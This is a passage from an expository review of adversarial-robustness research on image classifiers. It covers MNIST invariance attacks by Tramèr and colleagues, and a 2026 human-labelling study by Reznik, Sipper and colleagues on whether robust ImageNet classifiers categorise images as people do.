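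Their argument starts from the size, $\varepsilon^*$, of the smallest change that makes people assign an image to a different class. Norms match human judgement poorly, so some larger changes usually leave the class the same. A network robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may still be fooled by some of these larger changes, but one robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must ignore at least one change that does alter the class, so no single limit avoids both errors.

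A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying images. If a distance always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, one could classify every image correctly by keeping one labelled picture from each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, because only there had researchers achieved robustness to large changes:

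1. Take a handwritten digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the training images of other digits, allowing slight shifts and rotations, for the one closest to it, such as a 3.
3. Change the 8 towards that 3 within a fixed limit.
4. Ask people what the result shows. The attack succeeds if at least 70% agree on a new digit.

Forty people labelled the images. An attack that could change any pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), succeeded on 37 of 100 digits. An attack that changed only about 26 pixels on average succeeded on 55 of 100. A team member who altered digits by hand in an image editor succeeded on 88% of them.

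The table shows how often four networks agreed with people's new labels on the successful automated images.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Every pixel within 0.3 | Every pixel within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a different kind of defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

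All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. Some of these changes are larger than the defences were designed to handle, so not every figure counts as a broken defence. The samples are also small, since the automated attack at 0.3 succeeded on only 21 digits. But when the team trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, the networks that were more robust in the usual sense consistently agreed with people less often on these digits.

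One network was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it depended on the original label remaining right after the change.

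Such a network can do well on ordinary digits because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, it uses features that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, an 8 tends to contain more bright pixels than other digits, and counting bright pixels works even under large changes. Outside MNIST's centred, upright digits, the count is of little use for identifying an 8.

They also give a simple mathematical version. One feature, with values of −0.5 or 0.5, determines the true class. A second feature, with values of −1 or 1, happens to match the class in 99% of the cleaned-up training data. A network that uses only the second feature is about 99% accurate under any change of up to 0.99. But an attacker can reverse the true class by moving the first feature by 0.6, and the network's prediction won't change.

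Networks trained on shifted and rotated digits agreed with people more often, because this training made such shortcuts less reliable. But those also trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs. A limit of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of only about 6, so it wouldn't permit that swap, but it could permit a similar one if the bird were much smaller.

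Undefended networks can also be too stable. Earlier work found that two images that people label differently can produce nearly the same internal values in an ordinary network, and that such pairs are harder to find for robust networks. Adversarial training may therefore improve a network's internal representations while making its final labels too stable within a particular norm.

### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

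The digit experiments test changes within a norm limit. Outside that limit, adversarial training does not directly teach a network where one category should end and another begin. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers outside the limit, using generated images that two of the classifiers labelled differently.

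Researchers searched BigGAN's input values for pictures that one classifier confidently labelled as one class, such as "lion", and another confidently labelled as a different class, such as "race car". The search used no gradients. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and moved towards the more successful ones. The researchers used six pairs of classifiers and all 56 ordered pairs of eight classes, and kept the best three pictures for each combination, which gave 1,008 images.

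Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

A match rate near 50% is partly a result of the design, so it does not by itself show that a classifier is guessing. The two classifiers always disagree on these images, and the person has to choose one of their two answers. Every choice matches exactly one classifier, so the two match rates must average 50% however good or bad the classifiers are. The average of all four must also be 50%, since each appeared equally often. Even four classifiers that agreed with people on almost every ordinary photograph would average 50% on images selected this way.

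Reznik and colleagues reply, correctly, that no individual classifier had to score 50%. When they simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. But if one classifier had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The actual result shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. It doesn't show how far they all were from people.

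The match rate also stayed near 50% on images where people were unanimous or certain, but for the same reason this adds little evidence. A score that also took confidence into account didn't have this limitation, and it showed a weak match with people for two of the four classifiers.

Results from 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers were not used to make the images. On average, they matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, and the best of them did so 73.2% of the time. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers' average agreement above chance was a little over half that of people.

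These images were chosen because robust classifiers disagreed on them, so they may be unusually hard for other classifiers with similar training. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The gap is still consistent with the geometric finding that even robust networks' classes extend in many more directions than real photographs do.

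Among the 17 robust classifiers they compared, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people. They didn't include ordinary classifiers, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training makes classifiers agree more with people. Earlier work they describe suggests that it does. When researchers made small images on which a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust network.
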